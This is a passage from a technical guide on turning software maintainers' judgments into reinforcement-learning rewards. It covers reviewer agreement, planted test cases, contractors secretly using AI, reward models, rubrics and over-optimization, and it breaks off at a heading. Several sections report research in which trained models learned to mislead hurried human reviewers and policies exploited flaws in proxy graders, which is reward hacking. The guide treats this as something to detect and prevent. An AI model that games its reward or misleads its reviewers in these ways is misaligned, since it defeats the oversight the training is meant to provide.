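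None of these statistics measures whether a reviewer is consistent over time. The team can check this by giving maintainers some of the same patches again after a few weeks, without telling them. If a maintainer repeats 95% of her own verdicts but agrees with a colleague on only 75%, the two probably hold different standards. If she repeats only 76%, her own inconsistency could explain most of the disagreement. Maintainers may remember a patch, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

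Planted cases with known answers test accuracy as well as consistency. The team might take a sound patch and introduce a bug that the tests miss. It shouldn't assume that a previously merged patch is good, since METR's maintainers accepted only about 68% of those. Published labels can also be wrong. Namazov and colleagues found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labeled "no violation" in an older collection of human-rights cases were labeled correctly. The court had declared most of the others inadmissible, so it had never decided whether a violation occurred.

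A few planted cases are not enough to judge a person's accuracy. A maintainer who judges 90% of cases correctly will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time.

### How often experts agree

Experts agree more about concrete questions than about feelings or overall merit. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited nine people who had passed China's national legal qualification exam. The experts judged simulated mediations on a five-level scale, with three experts and 50 mediations for each of three measures. They rated how satisfied the parties were, how far the parties had reached consensus, and how likely the dispute was to end in court. Three language models rated the same cases. The table gives kappas:

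| Measure | Two experts, on average | DeepSeek-V3 and the experts' majority | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.344 | 0.358 | 0.409 to 0.557 |
| Consensus | 0.529 | 0.519 | 0.820 to 0.905 |
| Litigation risk | 0.613 | 0.672 | 0.679 to 0.765 |

DeepSeek-V3 seems to match the experts about as well as they match each other, but the comparison favours the model. Chen and colleagues compared each expert with another individual, but compared the model with the majority of three. A majority is normally less erratic than one person, so it is easier to agree with.

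The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study agreed much less, although they had similar training and a shared rubric. The ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, below the 0.40 that the researchers treat as the usual minimum. Agreement was highest on ADHD and lowest on responses about suicide and self-harm, where consistent labels matter most. Psychiatrists sometimes disagree about patients too. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of a standard diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

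On one factor, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which means that the psychiatrists' scores differed more than randomly paired scores would. This can happen without reviewers ranking the responses in opposite orders. If three reviewers gave every response scores of 1, 3 and 5 respectively, alpha would be about −0.5. Persistent differences in strictness may therefore explain part of the result, especially as some psychiatrists' scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A team that finds a negative alpha should compare the reviewers' average scores before concluding that they want opposite things.

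Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrow and reviewers have the material they need to answer it, as with the bankers' yes-or-no criteria and the fire-safety answers, where kappa was above 0.8.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

Modest agreement is compatible with fairly accurate reviewers. Take two maintainers who are each right 82% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make independent mistakes. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

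0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.6724 + 0.0324 = 0.7048

The maintainers agree with each other about 70% of the time, close to the 71% among GDPval's experts. If half of the patches are good and the maintainers are equally accurate on good and bad ones, their kappa is about 0.41. This calculation also assumes that every case has a right answer, which may not hold for judgments of overall merit.

More reviewers can improve on one person's accuracy. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, their majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

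0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If each maintainer is independently right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of five 94.2%. A third review cannot change the majority when the first two maintainers agree, so the team can ask for one only when they disagree. That happens on 32% of patches, so the team gets the same 89.6% accuracy with an average of 2.32 reviews per patch.

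The gain disappears if reviewers make the same mistakes. In the next table, every reviewer is 80% accurate, and only the proportion of errors they share varies. In the middle row, all reviewers misjudge the same 10% of patches and make independent errors on the rest.

| Errors | Agreement between two reviewers | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right | Limit with more reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
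| All independent | 68% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Half shared | 82% | 86.9% | 89.0% | 90% |
| All shared | 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Agreement rises down the table while the majority becomes less accurate. A team that looked only at agreement would prefer the reviewers in the last row, whose extra opinions add nothing. Planted cases are therefore worth the effort, and an adjudicator should also read some of the cases on which everyone agreed.

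### Three causes of disagreement

Reviewers may disagree because someone was careless, because the standard is unclear or because they value different things. The team can usually identify the cause from its records.

| Cause | What the records show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A reviewer contradicts her own earlier verdicts and misses planted faults | More time, shorter sessions, retraining or removal |
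| Unclear standard | Reviewers are consistent with themselves but cite different readings of the same rule | Rewrite the rule, add an example and review the affected cases again |
| Different values or professional schools | Reviewers understand the rule in the same way and still disagree after discussion | Keep each view separately and decide openly which one applies |

One careless reviewer can cancel the benefit of a small panel. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating. But in a panel of three reviewers who are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, replacing one with someone who answers at random lowers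 the majority's accuracy from 89.6% to 80%, the same as one of the original reviewers working alone. If the replacement is always wrong, accuracy falls to 64%. Planted cases with known answers would expose both kinds of behaviour fairly quickly.

Even careful reviewers will disagree if the rule they follow is ambiguous, so an unclear standard can be mistaken for carelessness. Tom's Hardware reports a Project Lily reviewer's complaint that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. If guidelines must change, the team should record which version each verdict followed. Otherwise two maintainers may appear to disagree when they applied different rules a month apart.

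Clear rules don't remove disagreements that come from raters' different values. When Jafari and colleagues interviewed the three psychiatrists, each explained their scores with a coherent approach to clinical work. One prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to cultural context. Jafari and colleagues argue that neither averaging the scores nor adding raters would resolve such disagreement.

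The evidence for distinct schools is limited because each approach had only one representative. The psychiatrists also did not rate any response twice, so the study cannot show how much of their disagreement came from individuals being inconsistent. A larger pool would help with both problems. It could show how common each school is and whether its members agree with one another, though it would not make the schools agree.

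Even so, an invented example shows what averaging can do. Two clinicians score three responses to a person in distress:

| Response | Safety-first clinician | Engagement-centred clinician | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers the person to a crisis service and stops | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Continues the conversation without a referral | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Does a little of both | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A policy trained on the averages would learn that the three responses are equally good, which neither clinician believes. A majority vote also hides the disagreement. If two clinicians prioritise safety and one prioritises engagement, the first response wins every time, and the final labels don't show that anyone objected.

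Researchers have tried to preserve such differences when turning judgments into reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, train a model to predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single one. A wide range can be a sign that people are judging by different criteria. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) learns separate reward models for groups with different preferences, then trains the policy to do as well as it can for the group it serves worst. Both methods need data that records disagreement, so they are harder or impossible to use if a team stores only the majority verdict. People still have to decide whose preferences should count.

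For the maintainers, the right verdict on a patch often depends on the project. One project's policy may be to make the smallest possible change and another's to fix the underlying cause, so opposite verdicts on similar patches can both be right. The team can add each project's policy to its tasks and ask reviewers to apply it regardless of their own preferences.

### Errors that reviewers share

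Maintainers with similar training and time pressure may overlook the same faults. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because rewarding a policy for convincing reviewers encourages the faults they overlook.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with rewards based on human feedback, then asked people to judge the models' answers within 3 to 10 minutes. The models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs. Training made the models better at convincing people but not at doing the tasks correctly. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on programming. After training, some of the programs were harder to read, and some passed the tests that reviewers wrote but failed others.

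The models were much weaker than current ones and the reviewers had little time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to maintainers who can spend an hour running the code. But the mechanism is a reason to measure reviewers' accuracy again during a run. A maintainer who catches 90% of planted bugs at the start may catch fewer once the policy has learned to write convincing patches. New planted cases should therefore imitate the current policy's style, and a few patches should get a much slower review with additional tests.

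Adding more AI judges may not expose an error, since they can all make the same one. In Chen and colleagues' study, the three models agreed with each other on consensus far more than any of them agreed with the experts' majority. A vote among the three would therefore mostly have repeated their shared reading, whether or not it was correct.

### AI help for reviewers

AI can help reviewers by pointing out possible errors for them to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to those written by human contractors in 63% of cases. The models also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

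In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. People relied on it too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them search results and other evidence led to more appropriate trust. For a code review, this suggests showing the maintainer an input that makes the patch fail before showing any opinion on whether to accept it, because the maintainer can run the input and see the failure.

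#### Contractors who used AI in secret

Undisclosed AI help is a different problem, because the team then records an AI system's judgment as a person's. In September 2026, Cox reported that contractors had lost work on OpenAI's models because they used AI to do it. He drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said people had been removed for this reason. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they described as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said it prohibits using language models on its projects and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

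According to Cox, the people who check contractors' work look for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and unusually fast completion. One document bars them from using AI detectors, which it calls unreliable, and from telling contractors what raised suspicion. It also bars them from using AI, including Grammarly and AI translation, to review work or write comments.

These accounts show that the practice exists, but not how common it is or how it affected any model. One contractor told Cox that many people in a group of thousands had been caught, but this is an impression, and even a count would leave out those who hide it well. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises *New Scientist* interviews with people who do similar work. One said that only the most careless get caught, since anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid its usual habits. Another, afraid of losing her income,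 first used AI to check her work against the guidelines and later put everything through it. Clearer guidelines and less abrupt dismissals might have removed part of her reason to start.

Even a minority of reviewers who secretly use a chatbot can affect a panel's verdicts. If one reviewer in five copies the same chatbot's verdicts, at least two of three randomly chosen reviewers will be copying it on about 10% of cases, and its verdict will be the majority verdict in those cases. Measured agreement would rise because the copied verdicts match.

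The team can look for signs of chatbot copying in reviewers' verdicts as well as in their writing style. It can mix in patches that senior maintainers have rejected for a clear reason but that popular chatbots accept. A reviewer who accepts most of these may be copying a chatbot or may make the same mistakes on their own, and in both cases their verdicts add little to an LLM judge's. A short conversation about one of the patches will often show whether the reviewer copied, because someone who has read the code can explain which lines led them to their verdict.

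## Turning reviewers' judgments into reward

The maintainers' forms contain verdicts, rankings and written reasons, but training needs a numerical reward for every rollout. The team can use a maintainer's verdict as the reward for the patch she read. It can also use many judgments to build a grader for the patches nobody reads. The grader lets the maintainers' judgments inform rewards for many more patches than they read, but the policy can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

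### Using a verdict directly

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method of training language models, converts each reward into an advantage, which compares the rollout with the others on the same task. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the formula as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

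The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the policy writes four patches for the missing table row, and the first two pass the tests. A maintainer then reads the second patch and rejects it:

| Patch | Reward from tests | Advantage | Reward after review | Advantage after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
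| Second | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Third | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Fourth | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

Before the review, the group's mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Afterwards they are 0.25 and about 0.43, so one verdict changes all four advantages. The update now reinforces the first patch much more strongly, although nobody has read it. If that patch has the same fault as the second, the update still reinforces the fault on balance, because the first patch's advantage is +1.73 and the second's is −0.58. A maintainer who rejects a patch should therefore check the other passing patches in the group for the same fault.

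The effect of a rejection depends on the other rewards. If all four patches pass the tests, the group provides no learning signal. Rejecting one creates a signal of −1.73 for that patch and +0.58 for each of the others. If only one patch passes and the maintainer rejects it, all four rewards are 0. This prevents a harmful update, but the policy learns nothing from the task.

Pass/fail rewards often leave the policy nothing to learn from a hard task, because every attempt in a group gets the same reward. Bansal and colleagues note that if each attempt succeeds with probability p, all eight attempts in a group receive the same reward with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. For a task that the policy solves 10% of the time, this is 43%. Maintainers could recover a signal by scoring eight failed attempts from 0 to 1 according to how close they came to succeeding. But they would have to score the whole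 group. If a maintainer gives a good patch 0.7 while an unread patch keeps the 1 it got for passing the tests, the update favours the unread patch.

Using reviewers' judgments directly as reward also slows the run. With 256 rollouts per update, escalating a tenth of them means about 26 reviews. If each review takes half an hour and 13 maintainers share the work, every update waits an hour. If the computation for one update takes ten minutes, 200 updates take about 33 hours without review and 233 hours with it, even with maintainers available day and night.

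The team can avoid the wait by training on other groups and using the verdicts when they arrive, but by then the policy has changed. GRPO compares the current probability of each token (a word or part of a word) with its probability when the policy wrote it, and stops adjusting that probability once the ratio has passed a limit in the desired direction. Bansal and colleagues set the limits at 28% for increases and 20% for decreases. A late verdict therefore has no effect on tokens whose probabilities have already moved that far in the desired direction. Holding back escalated groups also temporarily weights training towards tasks that the tests handle well.

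Using the maintainers' verdicts directly as reward causes a delay, but with no learned grader in between, the policy can exploit only the maintainers' own mistakes. This works best when there are few escalations and each verdict matters, such as when the only patch that passes changes shared code.

### A reward model from comparisons

To score patches that nobody reads, the team can train a reward model on maintainers' choices between two patches for the same issue. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians. It assumes that each output has a score r, and that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one output to the other:

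P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the reward model gives patch A a score of 2 and patch B a score of 1, it predicts that a maintainer will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%.

Training adjusts the model to make the maintainers' actual choices more probable. For each comparison, the loss is

loss = −log P(preferred output beats the other)

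If the maintainer chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If she chooses B, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together or reverses them. Training changes the scores in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave to the actual choice, so a choice of B moves them almost three times as much as a choice of A. If 73 of 100 maintainers prefer A, a score difference of about 1 fits their choices best. The difference therefore reflects both how much better A is and how consistently people notice.

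Once trained, the reward model can score every rollout in seconds. But a comparison does not show why the maintainer chose A. If the better patches in the training data also tend to be longer, the model may learn to reward length. Even if all eight patches are bad, the one the model scores highest gets a positive advantage. This helps training if that patch is the closest to a real fix, but does harm if it only looks that way.

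### How over-optimization develops

The longer a policy trains against an imperfect reward model, the more of its gains in reward come from the model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model in place of human reviewers. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked both scores. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

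They found that a simple formula predicts the gold score from the distance between the policy and the starting model. The usual measure of this distance is KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. With d as its square root, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning is

gain = d × (α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly quality improves at first and β how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. Both depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. Take invented values of α = 2 and β = 1:

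| d | KL divergence | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 2.7 | 7 | 2.7 |
| 5.0 | 25 | 2.0 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |

Quality peaks at d = 2.7, and by d = 7.4 the entire gain is lost. If better judgments improve the reward model enough to lower β to 0.8, the peak moves to d = 4.5 and rises to 3.6, which allows more training and a better result.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that larger policies gained less from the optimization but over-optimized by a similar amount, so a more capable policy did not remove the problem. They also tried a common safeguard, a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model. At a given distance from that model, the penalty raised the proxy's score but did not measurably raise the gold score.

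Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula describes over-optimization in DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for length, which policies are known to exploit, did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

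More recently, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the number of comparisons to the prediction. A 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied the judgments for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the resulting law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. A team could in principle use such a law to estimate how much training a given number of judgments can support. But the evidence comes from a model's judgments, which are more uniform than those of several maintainers with different standards.

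### Rubrics from expert judgments

A rubric lets reviewers state their standard in words instead of leaving a model to infer it from choices. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish analytic rubrics, which score each aspect of quality on a scale, from atomic ones, which break it into yes-or-no items. Bansal and colleagues, who work at the investment company Vanguard, published a small analytic example in October 2026. Their policy rewrites a user's question as a search query, and they built its reward in four steps:

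1. Experts graded about 100 rewrites by whether the resulting documents answered the question, and explained their grades.
2. The team turned the explanations into four criteria with fixed weights: keeping the user's intent (0.35), keeping names and other key details (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15).
3. The team checked that an LLM judge using the rubric ranked rewrites as the experts did.
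4. The judge then scored every rewrite during training, giving 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion.

A rewrite that scores 2, 1, 2 and 0 earns 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 0, or 0.725 out of 1. The final reward combined this rubric score, which made up 15% to 45% of the total, with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer.

| Reward used in training | Groups with a learning signal | Answer found in top three results |
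|---|---|---|
| No training, original question | – | 71.9% |
| Pass/fail search result | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search result | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search result and rubric | 43.9% to 44.6% | 73.6% to 74.0% |

The graded search score accounts for nearly all of the increase in usable groups, yet it did no better than leaving the question unchanged. The rubric added few usable groups but raised accuracy by about two percentage points, so its value came from what it rewarded, not from the extra groups. The exact weight made little difference. Two LLM judges not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher with the rubric, which is some evidence that the policy did not merely learn to score well with its grader.

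Bansal and colleagues ran their test on Natural Questions, a public set of general questions with known answers, rather than on financial documents. The search score relied on those answers, so the study does not show that a rubric is enough by itself. For the software team, tests could replace the search score. A patch that fails them would earn 0, and a patch that passes would earn 0.5 plus half its rubric score. A passing patch with a rubric score of 0.725 would earn about 0.86, and a passing patch that duplicated a helper function would earn less.

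#### Criteria that emerge from working with an agent

Experts often cannot list their criteria until they see work that violates them. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (September 2026), Wang, Gandhi and colleagues collected criteria while people worked with an AI agent. Thirty people each did 20 tasks, either writing abstracts for research papers or making charts. They could send the agent messages, change its plan, edit its files and correct its rubric. After each round, a language model turned the person's actions into new criteria, which the person could amend.

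The researchers then applied different rubrics to the agent's first attempts, which the participants had gone on to revise:

| Source of the rubric | Average score, abstracts | Average score, charts |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 98.3% | 88.7% |
| Interaction with the agent | 82.3% | 66.4% |

The language model's rubric flagged almost nothing in abstracts that people then chose to change. Rubrics that people wrote on their own caught about as many failures as the interactive ones on abstracts, but 17.9 points fewer on charts. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, who wrote one general list for all 20 tasks. A lower score also doesn't prove that a rubric is better, because a mistaken criterion lowers scores too. And each interactive rubric came from corrections to the same first attempt, so it was bound to catch that attempt's faults.

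In this study the rubrics mainly measured quality. The researchers trained the agent's weights with DPO on pairs of first attempts and final versions after human help. On 30 new tasks of each kind, the average score rose from 88.0% to 93.0% for abstracts and from 86.2% to 91.2% for charts. The software team could collect similar pairs whenever a maintainer corrects a patch instead of only rejecting it.

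Corrections also contain information that comments lack. In a separate test, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues gave the agent written lessons drawn from past sessions. On charts, lessons from messages alone raised its score from 66.4% to 68.0%, while lessons from all the participants' actions raised it to 75.6%.

About 70% of the criteria were ones that most other participants also applied, and the rest were personal. A team that builds a rubric from one maintainer's sessions should therefore have others check it before using it to reward patches for every project.

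### Written critiques as training data

A judge that guesses between two answers will be right half the time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined judges that write a critique of both answers before choosing. When the choice was right, the critique was still wrong or trivial in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rewarding a judge only for correct choices therefore also rewards bad reasons, which may lead it to choose wrongly on other pairs.

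Their remedy is to compare the judge's critique with one that a person wrote about the same pair. A language model extracts the main points from both and calculates F1, which combines the share of the judge's points that the person also made (precision) with the share of the person's points that the judge found (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The judge earns 0 for a wrong choice and 1 for a right one. A right choice also earns a bonus if the F1 score between the judge's list of faults and the maintainer's is above 0.5. Suppose the maintainer names two faults and the judge names three. If two match, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. If only one matches, F1 is 0.4. Rewarding recall alone tended to lead to reward hacking, presumably because a judge can raise its recall by listing as many faults as possible.

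Comparing a critique with a human's can penalize a good critique for naming a real fault the human did not mention. It is still better than asking a language model whether the critique is sound. On 49 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5 mini was right 86% of the time when it compared main points with a human critique, but 49% of the time when it judged the critique without one.

People had written critiques for only some of the training pairs. Giving the bonus only on those pairs worked worse than giving no bonus, which Wang and colleagues attribute to inconsistent rewards. They instead trained a second model on those pairs to predict the bonus for the rest. This model became less accurate as the judge's style of critique changed, unless they updated it at every training step. With those updates, the resulting judge did about as well as one trained with human critiques throughout.

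The critique bonus improved the judge moderately. Across seven benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.6% without the bonus. The paper reports an average of 64.8% with it, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. The effect was clearer when Wang and colleagues used each judge to train the same policy for 100 steps and compared the results on Arena-Hard. The policy trained with the critique-based judge won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, averaged over four LLM judges, and it wrote shorter answers. With the bonus, each step of training the judge took 26% longer for the 7-billion-parameter model and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter model.

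### Updating the proxy as the policy changes

All of these graders become less reliable as the policy's output moves away from the work on which people trained or checked them. Ye and Benton tested the obvious response, which is to stop, collect new expert feedback and rebuild the grader. A stronger language model stood in for the human expert, so the results concern how much expert feedback is needed for training, not how well people provide it.

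The experiments covered two tasks that have no answer key:

- Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert.

The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output and then scored it from 0 to 100. The proxy was a copy of the policy's own starting model, acting as a judge. Training followed a loop:

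1. Train the policy against the proxy's scores.
2. Have the expert score a sample of new outputs at intervals.
3. Stop when the expert's scores fall while the proxy's scores still rise.
4. Collect new critiques of the current policy's outputs.
5. Update the proxy with them and resume training.

Ye and Benton first set an upper limit by training each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 scores and raised quality by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Training could not continue indefinitely, even with the expert's own scores, because the outputs eventually became too alike. The results below are shares of these gains, so 35% for stories means about 14 points.

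| How the proxy learned | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Only from the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| From rubrics in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| From fine-tuning on fewer critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| From fine-tuning on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

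#### Prompting and fine-tuning

In the prompting experiments, the expert model wrote rubrics based on ten examples. Ye and Benton generated 10 to 20 candidate rubrics, kept the three that best matched the expert and averaged their scores. After every 50 training steps, they checked 100 outputs. Most of the expert's work was choosing rubrics and watching for over-optimization, rather than writing the rubrics.

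The first rubric update helped with stories, but later ones added little. For research plans, rubrics did no better than the expert's original instructions, perhaps because Haiku 4.5 was already a competent judge. Putting complete examples of the expert's grading into the prompt worked only for stories, and only when each topic had its own examples.

Fine-tuning, which changes the proxy's parameters, was much more effective. The smallest version for stories began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 after every 500 training steps. Fine-tuning on too few critiques at first made the proxy agree less with the expert, so a team with only a few hundred is probably better off writing a rubric.

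The critiques mattered more than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy to predict only the score, the policy over-optimized within 200 steps after every update, even with as many samples as in the largest version. In another variant, they gave the proxy the expert's critique but not the score, had it write its own grading, and then trained it to produce that grading without the critique. This proxy did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores. So maintainers may not need to agree on a numerical scale if they clearly explain what is wrong.

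#### Choosing samples

Ye and Benton also tested whether some outputs improve the proxy more than others. From about 100 candidates, they chose outputs at random, those on which the proxy's repeated scores varied most, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. The selection method made no difference to how well the resulting proxy matched the expert. Two prompts written from the same outputs differed more from each other than the selection methods did.

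The result applies to choosing a few examples for a prompt. Selection may still help when a team has thousands of critiques for fine-tuning. Escalation is also still useful, because a verdict on an escalated patch corrects that patch's reward whether or not a grader learns from it.

#### Why judgments must come from the current policy

A further test by Ye and Benton shows why feedback has to be fresh. They restarted training on stories from the beginning, using proxies saved at different stages of the earlier run. All the proxies matched the expert about equally well at first, but the one trained only on the untrained policy's stories became less reliable after several hundred steps. Training achieved the full gain only with proxies that had also learned from later stories. The early proxy had no feedback on the kinds of story that training eventually produced, so it could not learn which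 of them were bad.

Likewise, if a reward model was trained when the software team's policy wrote short, clumsy patches, its training data may include no polished patches that handle only the printed case. The team should collect new judgments on such patches and keep the old judgments too, so that the reward model can still detect earlier mistakes.

Over-optimization was hard to reverse, so a team that notices it late may want to restart from an earlier copy of the policy and train with the updated grader. Agreement between proxy and expert is only a rough guide to when this is necessary. In some later stages, the expert's scores fell even though the two still agreed more often than not. Measuring the agreement properly also took about 1,000 expert samples.

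The main uncertainty is how much of these savings would remain with human reviewers. The expert was one model with one set of instructions, so although its repeated scores for a story typically varied by 4 or 5 points, its standard was more stable than that of a group of maintainers. People also tire of writing critiques, and 3,000 critiques at 20 minutes each would take them 1,000 hours. Ye and Benton tried only two tasks and ran each method once or twice.

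### Refining demonstrations when judgments are unreliable

If reviewers are often wrong, any reward built from their judgments will contain many errors to exploit. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, used comparisons to improve the examples that a model imitates instead. Their method starts with a set of human-written answers of uneven quality:

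1. Split the answers in half and train one model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the questions from the half it did not see.
3. Ask reviewers to compare each original answer with the model's alternative.
4. Replace an original when reviewers prefer the alternative, up to a limit, such as 15% of the answers per round.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the revised set, and repeat.

The method works because a model trained on flawed answers often produces better ones, and because choosing the better of two answers is easier than writing a better one. Suppose 100 alternatives would correct a bad answer and another 100 would replace a good answer with a bad one. Reviewers who choose correctly 70% of the time accept 70 of the improvements and 30 of the mistakes, for a net gain of 40 good answers. The comparisons are essential even if some are wrong, because the trained model got worse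 when the researchers replaced originals without comparing them.

In most of the experiments, small language models served as unreliable reviewers of larger ones, on mathematics, database queries and safe responses to instructions. Refining the answers improved the model in all four settings, while DPO, given the same kind of comparisons, added little or nothing. DPO worked when the comparisons were perfectly reliable, but with unreliable ones it needed a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, which prevented the large changes needed to correct the model's errors. Refinement avoids this problem because each new model starts afresh and can differ greatly from the last.

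A study with people gave a similar result. Workers had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and at most a minute for each comparison. After two rounds of 1,000 comparisons, GPT-4o judged the model produced using the refined answers to be better than the one produced using DPO. Participants chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round, so the gains may shrink with repetition.

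Ye and colleagues did not test a separate reward model with reinforcement learning, so their results do not rule out the other approaches in this section. Hurried workers on easy questions also differ from careful maintainers on hard ones. But a team could use the method to benefit from rough judgments. Maintainers who lack time to run each patch could compare the policy's patches with the human-written ones in its training examples, and the team could then start reinforcement learning from the improved model.

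### Choosing a route

The choice depends mainly on how many judgments the maintainers can supply, how long training can wait for them, and how strongly training will optimize the policy against the resulting reward. The numbers of judgments below come from the experiments above where figures are available, and would vary with the task.

| Route | Judgments needed | Delay | Risk of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
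| Direct verdicts | One for every reward that people set | At every update, unless verdicts arrive late | Low, limited to mistakes that reviewers make |
| Reward model from comparisons | Usually thousands | Before training and at each refresh | High in long runs, because the model sees choices but no reasons |
| Rubric with an LLM judge | About 100 graded examples, plus regular checks | Short, since people can edit a rubric quickly | Moderate to high, as the planted-bias experiments showed |
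| Judge trained on critiques | About 3,000 at first, then 1,500 or more per update | Longest before training, then a pause at each update | Lower than with scores alone, but it grows between updates |
| Refined demonstrations | About 1,000 comparisons per round | Between rounds | Low, because there is no reward to exploit, but the model copies any errors that remain |

When patches change shared code, maintainers can override the tests on the escalated cases. Overrides alone would take too many reviews for code reorganisation, where nearly half of the passing patches were bad. For that task, the team could start with a rubric based on 100 patches and train briefly before checking the results.

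If the maintainers have 300 hours for this second kind of task and each patch takes half an hour, they can review 600 patches. That is too few to train a judge on critiques as Ye and Benton did, but enough for a rubric, a held-out set to validate it and a few later checks. If the team stores a written reason with each score, and a correction where possible, rather than the score alone, the same records can later help to train a judge or supply pairs for DPO.

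## Human checks during the run and before release

The reward does not reveal over-optimization, so someone has to examine the rollouts during training. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Studying the rewards more closely would probably not have helped. In simulations with a small neural policy, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) found that the same training record was consistent with several different histories of correctness. Telling them apart requires an audit that uses other evidence. Audits that covered more of the possible hacks at the start left fewer hacks at the end.

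Three technical reports describe how developers audited rollouts from agents that use tools over many steps. *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi, 2026) covers two large models trained mostly on programming. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the company General Reasoning trained to work in teams of agents. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) presents Occamy-1.0, a smaller model for office tasks.

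### What to record

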